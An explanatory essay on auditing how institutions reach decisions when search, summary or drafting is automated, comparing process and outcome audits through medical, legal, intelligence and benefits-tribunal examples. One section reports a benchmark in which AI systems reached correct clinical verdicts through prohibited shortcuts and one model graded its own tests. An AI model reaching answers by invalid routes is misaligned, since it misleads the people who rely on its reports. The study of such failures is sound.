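# Auditing how institutions reach decisions: evidence, dissent and uncertainty when parts of the work are automated

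## What a process audit examines

A process audit reviews how an institution reached a decision. The reviewer asks what evidence the decision-makers saw, what happened to any disagreement and how they stated their doubts. The reviewer judges these by what the institution knew, or could have known, at the time. An outcome audit reviews whether decisions turned out to be right, using information that becomes available later: subsequent events, a successful appeal, or a reference answer from experts who studied the same cases.

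An outcome audit and a process audit can reach opposite verdicts on the same decision. Suppose a panel refuses a disability claim after reading half the file, and the claimant turns out not to qualify. An outcome audit would pass that decision because it was correct, while a process audit would fail it because the panel didn't read all the evidence. The verdicts would be reversed for a panel that reads everything, reasons carefully and refuses a claimant whose illness no test could yet detect.

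What the institution "could have known" includes any letter in the file at the time of the decision, so such a letter counts against the institution even if no panel member read it, but a letter the doctor wrote a month later does not.

### Structure, process and outcome

The vocabulary comes from medicine. *Evaluating the Quality of Medical Care* (Donabedian, 2005; first published in 1966) describes three things a reviewer can look at. Structure is the setting, including facilities, equipment, staff qualifications, and how the place is run and paid for. Process is what the staff do, such as taking a complete history, choosing tests and justifying the diagnosis. Outcome is recovery, restored function or survival. Donabedian kept outcomes as the final test of whether care works, but pointed out that they do not show where the fault lies when care goes badly.

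In a public body, structure includes the number of panel members, their training and the software the body has bought. Many assurances about automated decisions are claims about structure. For example, a policy that a human reviews every case does not specify what the reviewer does in the few minutes available. Donabedian cautioned that the link from structure to process or outcome is often not well established, and the same caution applies here.

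Donabedian describes how a researcher named Lembcke had specialists re-examine the evidence behind diagnostic reports. In one hospital the pathologist had reported uterine hyperplasia, an overgrowth of the lining of the womb, in 60 to 65 per cent of the tissue samples taken by scraping. The true figure was between 5 and 8 per cent. A physician who acted on those reports might have reasoned faultlessly, and Donabedian accepted that a reviewer interested only in the physician's logic could give that physician a good rating. A process audit of the hospital must also examine the laboratory, because the laboratory is part of the hospital. The audit has to cover everything that fed the decision, including any program that searches or summarises a file, since such programs now often supply evidence as the pathologist did.

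### How it differs from an algorithm audit

An algorithm audit tests a system. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), a paper on social media regulation, says auditors usually simulate users, feed their clicks and visits to the system, and examine what it recommends. The paper leaves organisational measures and governance to older kinds of audit. Other papers use the term more broadly. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of audits of software for interpreting DNA evidence, allows the target to be one model or the wider arrangement of software and people. In *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025), audits follow an AI system through its whole life. The narrow sense is more useful here because it separates testing the tool from reviewing the institution that uses it.

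Testing the tool is not enough. In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) argue that problems often start outside the model, in the purpose somebody gave it or the assumptions of the people around it. They also show that a reviewer can learn a lot without examining the model's internal workings. To check whether an official relied on irrelevant information, the reviewer looks at the factors the designer selected, the data entered for that case and the outputs the official used.

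*Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) comes closest to showing the difference in practice. Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency, matches job seekers to vacancies using TalentClue, a commercial search platform. Galdón-Clavell examined about 497,000 pairings of candidate and vacancy from 2017 to 2022 and traced seven stages, only two of which are done by software. An employer sends a vacancy, the agency assigns it to an analyst, and the analyst turns it into filters and keywords. The platform then searches and returns profiles. The analyst picks a shortlist, and the employer makes the final choice.

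Men and women fared about equally overall, but for mid-salary jobs women reached the shortlist at about 79 per cent of the reference group's rate, and candidates aged 55 and over were absent, although they make up 15.6 per cent of the city's labour force. Nobody could tell which stage was responsible, because analysts did not record their keywords or the reasons for their shortlists, nobody recorded whom the platform had left out, and the vendor did not disclose its matching logic. An audit confined to the platform, which is roughly what New York City's Local Law 144 requires of hiring tools, would not have examined the analysts' work. Galdón-Clavell was measuring fairness between groups, whereas a process audit would also examine how the analyst had reasoned in individual cases.

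### Process review that institutions already carry out

Courts have the longest experience of examining how decisions are made. In England, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Judicial review* explains that a judge examines the way a public body made its decision and will not substitute the "correct" one. The body may make the same decision again, provided it does so lawfully. Cobbe and colleagues list what judges look for: the decision-maker must consider all relevant information and nothing irrelevant, must avoid even the appearance of bias, and may take advice but not hand the decision over entirely. The one exception to this focus on process is that a court can strike down a decision so unreasonable that no reasonable person could have made it. The Institute for Government describes that as a very high bar, which claimants rarely clear.

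American administrative law relies heavily on reasons, whereas English law imposes no general duty to give them. In 1981 the US federal road safety agency, NHTSA, withdrew a rule requiring airbags or automatic seatbelts in new cars, on the ground that manufacturers planned to fit belts that drivers could easily detach. In the leading case, *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (White, 1983), the Supreme Court held that an agency must examine the relevant data and connect the facts it found to the choice it made. An agency fails this test if it ignores an important aspect of the problem or offers an explanation that contradicts its own evidence, and judges may not supply a better reason for it. The Court found that NHTSA had not explained its decision adequately and had to reconsider it, but did not order the agency to require airbags.

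That precedent may weaken. The Regulatory Review's *The Future of the Duty to Engage in Reasoned Decision-Making* (2026) urges the Supreme Court to keep the demanding version of the duty. A reply, The Regulatory Review's *Some Doubts About the Duty of Reasoned Decision-Making* (2026), argues that the duty's support among the current justices is insecure. An older complaint is that the duty creates too much work. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) argues that records and reasons substitute for a review of substance that generalist judges cannot perform, and that they accumulate. One revision of an air-quality standard took three years, 700,000 comments and a 200-page preamble to change a single number. Caputo's remedy includes a new kind of record for AI-assisted decisions. An institution could respond to an audit's demand for reasons as it did in the air-quality case,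 by producing a great deal of paperwork.

Ombudsmen, officials who investigate complaints against public bodies, work under a firmer limit. The *Parliamentary Commissioner Act 1967* created the first British ombudsman, whose task is to find "maladministration". No statute defines the word, but the government guidance *Complaints to the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman* applies it to delay, poor decision making and inadequate service. According to the Legal Action Group's *The meaning of maladministration*, the term covers how a decision was reached and not its merits, so an ombudsman who finds no maladministration cannot question the decision itself.

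In practice the limit is hard to keep. Oxford University Press' *Chapter 13 Guidance on answering the critical questions* gives the example of "A Debt of Honour", an ombudsman's report on a compensation scheme for wartime internees that required a family link to Britain. If that rule had not caused resentment, there would have been no finding of maladministration. Process auditors should expect the same bias, because a reviewer who dislikes a result will look harder for a flaw in how it was reached.

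Hospitals hold mortality reviews, in which clinicians re-examine the care of a patient who died, and case conferences, in which staff discuss a difficult case. Both rely on the patient's notes, and Donabedian doubted that reviewers can always tell poor care from poor note-keeping. In a Michigan study of hospital stays, interviews with the attending physicians led reviewers to change their assessment in 12.6 per cent of cases. Other researchers found such interviews fruitless, because they had to either believe the doctor or conclude that the doctor was not telling the truth.

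The US intelligence agencies have the most explicit criteria. After the attacks of September 11, 2001 and the mistaken assessment that Iraq held weapons of mass destruction, Congress ordered regular reviews of finished intelligence reports. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) sets the criteria in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203). The current version, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), contains nine standards for the quality of written analysis. The table uses the informal short names that Bishop records in *Benchmarking Best Practices* (2024).

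| No. | Short name | What the analysts must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sourcing | Describe the quality and credibility of sources, data and methods |
| 2 | Uncertainty | Express and explain the uncertainty of major judgments |
| 3 | Distinguishing | Keep the underlying information apart from assumptions and judgments |
| 4 | Alternatives | Identify and assess other plausible explanations |
| 5 | Relevance | Address what the reader needs and what follows from the analysis |
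| 6 | Logic | Argue clearly and logically |
| 7 | Consistency | Explain how judgments have changed or stayed the same |
| 8 | Accuracy | Make the most accurate judgments the available information allows |
| 9 | Visual | Use maps, charts or tables where they help |

ODNI's evaluators grade a sample of each agency's reports on a four-point scale for each standard, although a single grader's scores are unreliable. They judge even accuracy by the information available at the time, so that standard assesses process rather than outcome. However, the evaluators grade only the finished report. An office could produce a well-sourced report after a meeting in which the senior analyst shouted everyone else down, and the report might not show it.

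People can still dispute an audit's verdict when its standards are written down. In February 2026 the CIA withdrew or ordered substantial revision of 19 reports after a presidential advisory board and then an internal review found that they fell short on tradecraft and political independence (Lyngaas, 2026, *CIA retracts intel reports that agency says failed to meet standards*). A former senior intelligence officer read the three reports the agency had published and found clear judgments, cited reporting and no policy advocacy (*When Intelligence Judgments Become the Problem*, The Contrarian). The other 16 were not published, so outsiders cannot settle the dispute over them. The episode suggests that who picks the cases and who appoints the reviewers can matter as much as the criteria.

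### Evidence, dissent and uncertainty

A process audit examines three things. The first is evidence quality, or whether the material that reached the decision-makers was relevant, sound and complete enough for the question. In the seatbelt case, the lower court had faulted NHTSA for not considering an airbag requirement at all. A grants committee that scores forty proposals from their one-page abstracts has a similar problem, as did the physicians in Lembcke's hospital.

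An audit of dissent handling examines what happened to an objection after someone raised it. Appeal courts preserve objections well. In the seatbelt case, four of the nine justices joined only part of the opinion, and Justice Rehnquist's separate opinion is printed beside the ruling. Committees are usually worse at this. If two of seven members argue against a proposal for an hour and the secretary writes "the committee agreed", an auditor will find no record of the objection. In a clinic, a nurse's doubt about sending a patient home may be spoken at the bedside but never entered in the notes. The intelligence standards cover dissent in one sentence, at the end of the seventh standard, under which analysts should fully consider significant differences of judgment and bring them to the reader's attention.

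Third, a process audit examines uncertainty communication, meaning whether one person's doubt reaches the person who acts on the information. For example, a radiologist writes "possible fracture", a junior doctor copies it into the referral letter as "fracture", and the surgeon never learns that there was a question. On a committee, an adviser may say "likely" to mean slightly better than even, while the chair takes it to mean nearly certain. ODNI defines the word as 55 to 80 per cent for this reason. Courts face the problem when an agency cites uncertainty as its reason for acting. NHTSA argued that it could not reliably predict an increase in seatbelt use, and the lower court replied that the agency would need a good justification for not gathering more evidence.

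Evidence, dissent and uncertainty overlap. If a nurse doubts that a patient should be discharged, that doubt is both dissent and evidence about the patient, and leaving it out makes the discharge letter sound more certain than the staff were.

### The steps of a decision, and an example

To find where any of this went wrong, an auditor needs to see the steps of the decision in order. The sequence below fits most decisions about individual cases, although few institutions use software at every step.

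| Step | What happens | Where software now sits |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | The institution receives the case and opens a file | Scanning, sorting, routing to a team |
| Search | Someone looks for the relevant material | Keyword search or a language model |
| Ranking | The material goes into an order of importance | Usually the same search tool |
| Summary | A short account replaces the long file | A language model |
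| Score | The case receives a rating, such as a level of risk | A statistical model |
| Draft | Someone writes a proposed decision with reasons | A language model |
| Human decision | A person or panel decides | None, though its members may have the outputs of every earlier step before them |
| Notice | The institution tells the person affected | Templates, generated letters |

US federal agencies alone reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, 445 of them "high-impact", according to Caputo. The count does not show how many of those uses precede a human decision, where a process audit has the most to examine. Some important choices are made before a case begins, such as which search tool to buy and how many results it should return, so Cobbe and colleagues start their own sequence at commissioning.

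In an invented example, a tribunal hears appeals against refusals of a disability benefit and decides 10,000 cases a year. Each file holds the claim form, the benefits agency's assessment, medical letters and notes of telephone calls, often several hundred pages in all. A language model, which is software that produces text from patterns learned over a very large body of writing, searches the file, ranks the passages it finds and writes a summary. Three panel members then read the passages and summary, with access to the full file, and decide the case. The tribunal could later hand scoring and drafting to the model too.

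Suppose an appellant's file has 300 pages, and a letter on page 212 says that she can walk only a few metres on most days. The search misses it. The panel members discuss everything in the summary, agree with each other and give tidy reasons for refusing the appeal. A reviewer reading only those reasons would probably pass them. An algorithm audit might establish how often the model misses such letters, but not whether any member opened the file or whether the tribunal ever checks what its search leaves out. If the same failure occurs in one file out of fifty, it affects 200 appeals a year.

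Other faults could arise in the same case even if the search had found the letter. The doctor may have written that the patient "can probably manage" a short walk, and the summary may have left out "probably". One panel member may have thought the agency's assessment was out of date but gone along with the others before anyone recorded the doubt.

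## Choosing between reviewing the process and reviewing the outcome

The tribunal in the example could audit its outcomes instead of how its panels reason. An outcome audit is hard to pass with tidy paperwork, and it measures what appellants care about most. But it works only if the tribunal can find out the right answer soon enough to act on it, and in enough cases to tell a real fault from chance, which many institutions can't do.

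### Why results can mislead

The simplest problem with reviewing outcomes is luck. Suppose an operation kills 8 per cent of patients and is still the best option for a heart condition. A physician who recommends it to a hundred such patients should expect about eight deaths, even if every recommendation was right. An auditor who judged by results would count about eight bad decisions and ninety-two good ones, although the physician made the same decision every time.

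Some results arrive too late, or at a time that makes them hard to score. In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, a chapter on judging intelligence analysts, Tetlock and Mellers (2011) imagine a specialist who in 1988 expected the Soviet Union to break up within ten years but not within five. It broke up in 1991. The specialist was right about ten years, wrong about five, and still much closer to the truth than most experts, so the verdict depends on which deadline the auditor picks. When a committee funds basic research, all its members may have left before the results arrive.

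An institution also sees only the results of the option it chose. A clinic that sends a patient home will probably hear if she collapses, but if it admits her, it never learns whether she would have been safe at home. A warning can also lead people to prevent the event it predicts, and then look mistaken. Tetlock and Mellers mention the Y2K problem, the fear that computers would fail when the year 2000 began. People still argue about whether the repairs averted a disaster or the danger was never large.

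If the tribunal treats a successful further appeal as proof that a panel was wrong, the error rate it finds will depend partly on who appeals. A person whom the panel wrongly refuses may be too ill or too discouraged to appeal, and a person who wrongly receives a benefit has no reason to.

### Outcome bias

Knowing the result also affects reviewers who are trying to judge only the process. This is outcome bias, the tendency to judge the quality of a decision by how it turned out. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, tested for it in five experiments. They gave participants all the relevant information that the decision-maker had, so the result was no reason to rate the decision differently.

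In the first experiment, 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania rated the decisions in 15 short medical cases. One case described a 55-year-old man whose chest pain had forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients die from it. His physician went ahead with the operation. The students read two versions, well apart in the questionnaire, one in which the man survived and one in which he died. On a scale from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (inexcusable), they rated the decision 0.85 on average when he survived and −0.05 when he died. The average difference across all the matched cases was 0.70 points. Many students remembered their earlier rating and repeated it, so the design probably understated the effect of the outcome.

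Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether the outcome should count when judging a decision. Seven said it should not, but those seven still showed outcome bias.

Later experiments tested some other explanations. Students may have blamed the physician for clumsy surgery, so in the fourth experiment Baron and Hershey told 29 participants that somebody else performed the operation. Participants still gave higher ratings after good results and also predicted that the lucky physicians would be more competent in future. In an experiment with simple money gambles, ratings fell by about 5 points on a 60-point scale when participants learned that the option the person turned down would have paid more.

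The fifth experiment, with 111 students, gives the strongest reason to doubt track records. Each student read about a classmate who chose twice between an ordinary deck of cards and a "mystery" deck with an unknown mix of red and black. A red card won $20 for both of them. Among students whose classmate started with the mystery deck, switched to the ordinary one and won both times, 13 became more willing to let the classmate choose for them again and one became less willing. Among those whose classmate made the same choices and lost, three became more willing and 12 less. The losing classmate had reasoned better, because drawing a black card from the mystery deck is a reason to switch and drawing a red one is a reason to stay.

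The best-known of these results comes from a small sample of twenty students. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated the first experiment in a preregistered study of 692 people recruited online, and found that outcomes affected how people judged the quality of decisions.

Professional reviewers show the same bias. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, took 21 cases in which an anaesthetic had gone wrong and wrote a second version of each, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. They divided the cases at random into two sets and sent them to 112 practising anaesthesiologists, who did not know the purpose of the study. Each reviewer rated the care as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge.

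The share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points when a temporary injury was changed to a permanent one, and rose by 28 points when a permanent injury was changed to a temporary one. The severity of the injury made a significant difference in 15 of the 21 pairs. The reviewers relied on their own sense of reasonable practice. Written criteria might have reduced the effect, but Caplan and colleagues did not test any.

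Outcome bias is a reason to prefer process audits, but it can also distort them. In a hospital mortality review, the reviewers know from the start that the patient died, which can bias their judgment of the care in every case. Outcome-blind review removes the source of the bias by not telling reviewers how the case ended.

Results can still be legitimate evidence about a decision. If a reviewer doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, a disaster is a fair reason to suspect a bad decision and open an inquiry. Baron and Hershey accept this, and add that an institution can learn about the odds it faces from the results of a series of similar decisions. They object to treating the result as further evidence once the reviewer has all the information the decision-maker had.

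### How many cases an outcome audit needs

Over enough cases, luck averages out. The number depends on how small a difference the institution wants to detect.

Suppose the tribunal changes its search tool and wants to know whether the share of correct decisions has risen from 80 to 85 per cent. It compares a group of cases decided with the old tool and a group decided with the new one. A conventional test accepts a 5 per cent chance of reporting a difference when there is none (the significance level) and an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference if it is real (the power). The number of cases in each group is then roughly:

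(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.85 × 0.15) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 900

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal-curve values for the significance level and the power. The middle bracket measures how much right-or-wrong results vary by chance. The last term is the square of the five-percentage-point difference, so halving that difference roughly quadruples the number of cases needed.

The tribunal decides the 900 cases needed for each group in less than five weeks, although somebody must still establish the right answer in all 1,800. A committee that makes ten decisions a year would need 90 years for each group. It can learn almost nothing from a single year, because its chance of getting at least nine of the ten right is 38 per cent if its members are right 80 per cent of the time, and 54 per cent if they are right 85 per cent of the time. Within a working life, it could detect only a very large difference.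 Telling 60 per cent from 80 per cent takes about 80 cases in each group, or eight years of decisions before a change and eight after it.

Even the tribunal would struggle to find the fault from the first example by measuring accuracy. If the search misses a letter in one file out of fifty, and every miss turns a right decision into a wrong one, accuracy falls by only two percentage points. Telling 80 per cent from 82 per cent takes about 6,000 cases in each group, which is more than a year's work for the tribunal, and the result still wouldn't show that the search was to blame. A reviewer who read 150 randomly chosen files in full would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the missed letters. This strongly favours process audits when the auditor already suspects a particular fault, but an unexpected fault might be easier to notice first in the results.

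### Right answers reached by bad routes

An outcome audit will pass a panel that reads only half the file but happens to be right, however many cases the audit covers. The clearest measurements of how often this happens come from software, because software can log everything it reads.

*CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI systems on the kind of question a hospital auditor asks about old records. Clinicians wrote 25 scenarios, and the researchers applied each to 30 patients, making 750 cases. The de-identified records came from one American medical centre. In one scenario, the system had to say whether a patient in intensive care developed an acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It could search notes, laboratory results and medical guidelines, and then had to choose one of four verdicts: yes, no, not enough data, or medically ambiguous.

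The clinicians also wrote rules for how to investigate each scenario. Some rules listed checks that a sound investigation had to include. Others prohibited shortcuts, such as:

- concluding that something happened to the patient from an administrative code alone
- treating the time when a doctor ordered a procedure as the time when staff performed it
- claiming that one event caused another when the record does not support it

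A language model compared each system's report and search log with these rules. Systems got no credit for checks that appeared in the report but not in the log. Chatrath and colleagues then calculated accuracy twice, first counting every correct verdict and then counting only those reached without a prohibited shortcut.

| System | Correct verdicts | Correct with no prohibited shortcut |
|---|---|---|
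| GPT-5.5 (smallest gap) | 76.1% | 71.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.9% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.2% | 67.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (largest gap) | 72.7% | 57.9% |

Among runs that produced a readable report, about one in five of Gemini 3.1 Pro's correct verdicts across all scenarios involved a shortcut, compared with about one in sixteen for GPT-5.5. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol differ in accuracy by half a percentage point, so an institution choosing between them on accuracy might reasonably pick the cheaper one. But they differ by almost ten points in the second column. Earlier work on medical language models also found unsafe steps behind correct diagnoses.

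One case shows that reviewing the process and reviewing the verdict can lead to different judgments of the same system. A patient with liver disease had fluid in the abdomen, but nobody had taken a sample of it, so the record could neither confirm nor rule out an infection there. The right verdict was "not enough data". Thirteen of the 16 systems answered yes or no, and seven of those ruled out infection without any test of the fluid. GPT-5.6 Sol identified an important possibility that had not been investigated but still answered "no". The three systems that gave the right verdict had documented none of the required checks.

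The figures depend on some contestable judgments. Three AI models voted on the correct verdicts, and clinicians who reviewed a sample of 70 agreed with 64. GPT-5.5 was one of the voters, the main grader and one of the systems under test, which raises a concern about possible bias because it also had the smallest gap. When a panel of five AI judges graded the investigations, they disagreed enough that 16 per cent of the rules were marked as contested.

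A deeper objection is that a shortcut that leads to the right answer may be harmless. Chatrath and colleagues did not test whether the systems that used shortcuts did worse in new hospitals. But a shortcut could still fail. The time a scan is ordered is a good guide to when it is done, until the scanner breaks down and patients wait a day. A process audit could find the problem beforehand, while an outcome audit would detect it only after wrong verdicts had accumulated.

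### Why few recorded failures prove little

Institutions that can't measure accuracy often point to a low number of complaints, incidents or successful appeals. A low number is weak evidence even when every failure is discovered. If a committee makes ten decisions and none fails, its true failure rate could still be as high as 26 per cent, because a committee with that rate would make ten decisions without a failure about one time in twenty.

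Institutions usually don't find out about many of their failures. If one in twenty of the tribunal's 200 appellants with a missed letter noticed and complained, it would receive ten complaints a year, and a manager could present that as an excellent record.

In *The Chancellor Trap*, Niu (2026) argues that digital administration makes this worse. The title refers to ministers in imperial China who controlled which documents reached the emperor. In Niu's account, software that sorts, ranks and drafts can play a similar role, and an administration that handles its errors smoothly inside the system may keep them from becoming public.

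To test this, Niu compared ten advanced industrial democracies from 2016 to 2024, using a United Nations index of online public services and a public database of AI incidents compiled largely from media reports. When a country's score rose by 0.1 on the index, which runs from 0 to 1, the database was about ten percentage points less likely to contain any incident for that country in the following year.

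The evidence is weak. The analysis has only 80 observations, each covering one country in one year, and the main estimate is significant only at the 10 per cent level. A second method gave a result significant at 5 per cent, but it could use only the 48 observations from the six countries that had some years with incidents and some without. Niu found no link between digitisation and the number of incidents per million people. With only ten countries, an unrelated change in a few of them, such as in press coverage of AI, could produce the same pattern.

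A stronger correlation would not show that harm goes unreported either, because the database would also contain fewer incidents if digital administrations were safer. Niu admits that these data can't distinguish safety from unreported harm, but points to Robodebt, an Australian scheme that raised debts automatically against welfare recipients, and to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. In both countries, digital services scored highly and harm built up for a long time with little public notice. These cases prove that harm can go largely unnoticed, but Niu chose them because they ended in scandal, so they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

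An auditor should therefore ask how a failure would get into the count. The appellant whose letter the search missed doesn't know that the panel never saw it, so she can't complain about it. A low number of complaints is informative only if someone also examines a random sample of the cases nobody complained about.

### How people behave when they know what the reviewer will judge

The argument for process audits so far has been based only on what an audit can detect. An audit also changes how people work, because they know somebody will judge them. Psychologists have compared process accountability, where people expect to justify how they reached a judgment, with outcome accountability, where they expect to answer for its accuracy.

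The early experiments mostly favoured process accountability. In their review, *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014) report that Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) found it led to better-calibrated judgments. Things that a well-calibrated person calls 70 per cent likely prove true about seven times in ten. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared outcome accountability to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball player, which adds pressure but no advice on how to do it. In other experiments, people who had to justify their methods searched for information more thoroughly and were less inclined to keep investing in a failing project.

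The advantage of reviewing the process depends on the task. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three studies in which people made predictions from several pieces of information. Process accountability improved judgments when each piece simply added to or subtracted from the answer. The advantage did not carry over to tasks where the meaning of one piece depended on another, as when two drugs are each safe alone but dangerous together. De Langhe and colleagues explain that having to justify a method helps people work out what each factor contributes, but does not help with judgments that rest on recalling similar cases, which is how people tend to handle factors that interact.

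Patil and colleagues doubt that the laboratory results apply to real organisations. Participants usually had to justify their methods without knowing which methods the evaluator preferred, so the safest course was to think carefully and consider every side. Employees generally know what the evaluator wants and can protect themselves by following the approved procedure, even if it is a poor one. They also suspect that the experiments treated the groups differently. People under process accountability often expected a conversation about their thinking, while people under outcome accountability often got only a bonus for accuracy. At least one study, *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use*, found no benefit from process accountability.

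The most serious challenge to process accountability comes from a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from August 2014 to June 2015. Its 1,850 participants could forecast up to 137 world events, such as whether a European Union country would report a case of Ebola by a certain date. The researchers gave the main groups the same forecasting training and randomly assigned people to process accountability, outcome accountability or an equal mixture of both.

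Half of the process score came from habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier tournaments, such as updating forecasts often and linking to sources. The other half came from fellow forecasters, who rated the written reasons without seeing the forecast. The outcome group received only accuracy scores, in the form of Brier scores. A Brier score adds up the squared gaps between the probability given to each possible outcome and what happened, so 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst. A person who gives an event a 75 per cent chance scores 0.125 if it happens.

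| What forecasters had to answer for | Brier score of the group's average forecast (lower is better) | How often their written reasons led a reader to change a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Process | 0.33 | 10.6% |
| Both equally | 0.30 | 9.9% |
| Outcome | 0.28 | 8.2% |

The outcome group was more accurate than the process group, and its lead grew during the season. The differences between individual forecasters were smaller, and at that level the researchers could not distinguish the mixed group from the outcome group. The process group was better at explaining its reasoning to others. When readers changed their forecasts, they improved them 85 per cent of the time, whichever group had written the reasons.

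This is a difficulty for process auditors, because most institutions could not produce a process score as good as this one. The researchers had three years of data on which habits went with accuracy, but rewarding people for those habits worked less well than rewarding accuracy directly. People may have clicked on more news stories because clicking seemed diligent, without thinking harder about the news. The researchers acknowledge that they tested only one version of process accountability and that a better version might have improved the results.

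The tournament also had nearly ideal conditions for outcome accountability. Each question had a clear answer, and forecasters received accuracy scores about three times a month. A benefits tribunal gets far less clear and frequent feedback, and a committee that meets to approve a dam gets even less. The result is a good reason to review outcomes where feedback like the tournament's is available, but it does not show that a tribunal could improve its panels by scoring them on the few cases that go to a further appeal.

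People can also manipulate either kind of measure. Tetlock and Mellers describe managers at H. J. Heinz who received bonuses only if earnings rose each year. The managers changed the timing of shipments and paid in advance for services, at a cost to the company. Forecasters could pick easy questions or explain away their errors as "almost right". Process accountability can decay into paperwork that staff write to impress their superiors. Tetlock and Mellers conclude that neither system is safe enough to use alone.

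### A rule for choosing

The choice depends mainly on whether reliable results are available. Before relying on an outcome audit, an institution should check that it can learn the right answer in nearly all its cases, including those where it refused or did nothing. It also needs those answers while it is still using the same procedures and software, and it needs enough of them to detect a difference it would act on.

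| Situation | What to use | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable results arrive quickly for nearly every case, and there are hundreds or thousands of cases | Mainly an outcome audit, with a small process sample to find bad routes to right answers | A weather service's rain forecasts |
| Results are late, missing, disputed or few | A process audit | A committee making ten decisions a year |
| There are many cases, but reliable results for only some of them | Both | The benefits tribunal |
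| The institution owes people a fair hearing or reasons | A process audit in every case, plus an outcome audit where results allow | A court or licensing body |

An institution that uses both kinds of review should finish the process review before the reviewers learn how the decisions turned out. It can then compare the findings. If decisions pass the process review but turn out wrong more often than the known risks would explain, the review criteria probably miss something important, and the institution should revise them. If decisions fail the process review but turn out right, the auditor should find out whether the staff or the software is using a shortcut, and when that shortcut would stop working.

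## Setting up the audit: auditors, access, records and sampling

Before the benefits tribunal can audit its process, somebody has to decide who the auditors will be, what they may see, which records the tribunal must keep for them and which of its 10,000 cases they will examine. These choices depend on one another. A sample of 300 files is of little use if the tribunal has deleted the search logs for half of them, or if the auditors have no right to read the logs.

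### Who audits

Caputo proposes that US agencies using AI have three kinds of auditor working together: a unit inside the agency, an outside government body, and a central reviewer for the systems that matter most.

An internal unit knows the files and can open the software without negotiating for access. It can check a few cases every week, so it has the best chance of noticing a fault soon after an update. Caputo considers such units necessary but insufficient, because they may lack independence or share the blind spots of the teams they review. In the tribunal, for example, the head of the unit would probably report to the manager who bought the search tool.

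Outside auditors can publish findings that the institution dislikes. In the United States they include the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, and the inspectors general, who investigate individual agencies and report to both Congress and the agency's head. Most other countries have a national audit office. Caputo accepts that the American bodies would need more technical staff. Outside auditors also visit rarely. If an audit office examines the tribunal every three years, a fault introduced by a software update could affect several hundred appeals before the next audit.

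Caputo models the central reviewer on the White House office that examines major regulations. The reviewer would concentrate on systems that affect many people, influence high-stakes decisions or operate in sensitive areas such as policing, immigration and benefits. If a dozen agencies bought the same faulty search tool, a central reviewer would be well placed to notice. But a reviewer in the White House would answer to the president, whose administration has told agencies to adopt AI faster. An independent agency would offer the reviewer less protection from the president than it once did, because in June 2026 the Supreme Court ended Congress's power to shield the heads of such agencies from dismissal. Caputo leaves open where the reviewer should sit.

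After a royal commission reported on the Robodebt scheme in 2023, the Australian government said it would consider a statutory agency to audit automated decisions, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*.

The tribunal could reasonably divide the work between its own unit, which would check cases every week, and an outside body, which would draw the annual sample and review some of the unit's files again without seeing its findings. The outside body should choose the files because the choice of cases can matter as much as the criteria, as the dispute over the CIA's withdrawn reports showed.

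### Limits in courts, clinics and committees

Judicial independence restricts who may audit a court. A government department that graded rulings could put pressure on judges, so a judicial council or senior judges would normally have to run the audit. Many courts also keep their deliberations secret. In France, for example, judges may not reveal what they said to each other, and courts do not publish dissents. An auditor there could still examine the file, the search logs and the published reasons. That would be enough to find the missed letter on page 212, but not to learn what happened to a doubt that a judge kept quiet or was outvoted on.

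In American hospitals the main obstacle is privilege, a legal protection against forced disclosure. To varying degrees, state laws shield peer review, in which doctors assess each other's work, from malpractice lawsuits. The federal Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 also protects material a hospital prepares for a registered patient safety organisation, though not the patient's own medical record. This protection may let doctors criticise colleagues more frankly, but the patient may never learn what they concluded. A hospital can lose the protection by sharing a review with the wrong outsider, so the auditor and the hospital's lawyers should agree on a legal route before the auditor reads any files.

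Committees also worry that advisers may stop writing their doubts down if they expect an auditor to quote them. US agencies can often withhold advice and opinions that came before a decision, although they usually have to release the facts. An auditor may have stronger powers to see these records than a member of the public. As a compromise, the auditor could read drafts and minutes in confidence and publish only totals, such as the number of decisions in which somebody recorded an objection.

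### Getting access

An auditor has to know that a program took part in a decision before asking for the program's logs. Australia's Information Publication Scheme legally requires agencies to publish how they make decisions affecting the public. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), which regulates freedom of information, searched the websites of 23 federal agencies with legal authority to automate decisions, to test how easily an outsider could find out whether they do. OAIC's *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act* found that four agencies disclosed under the scheme that they automate decisions. Nine mentioned automation without confirming that they use it, and ten did not mention it. None had published a policy on automating decisions.

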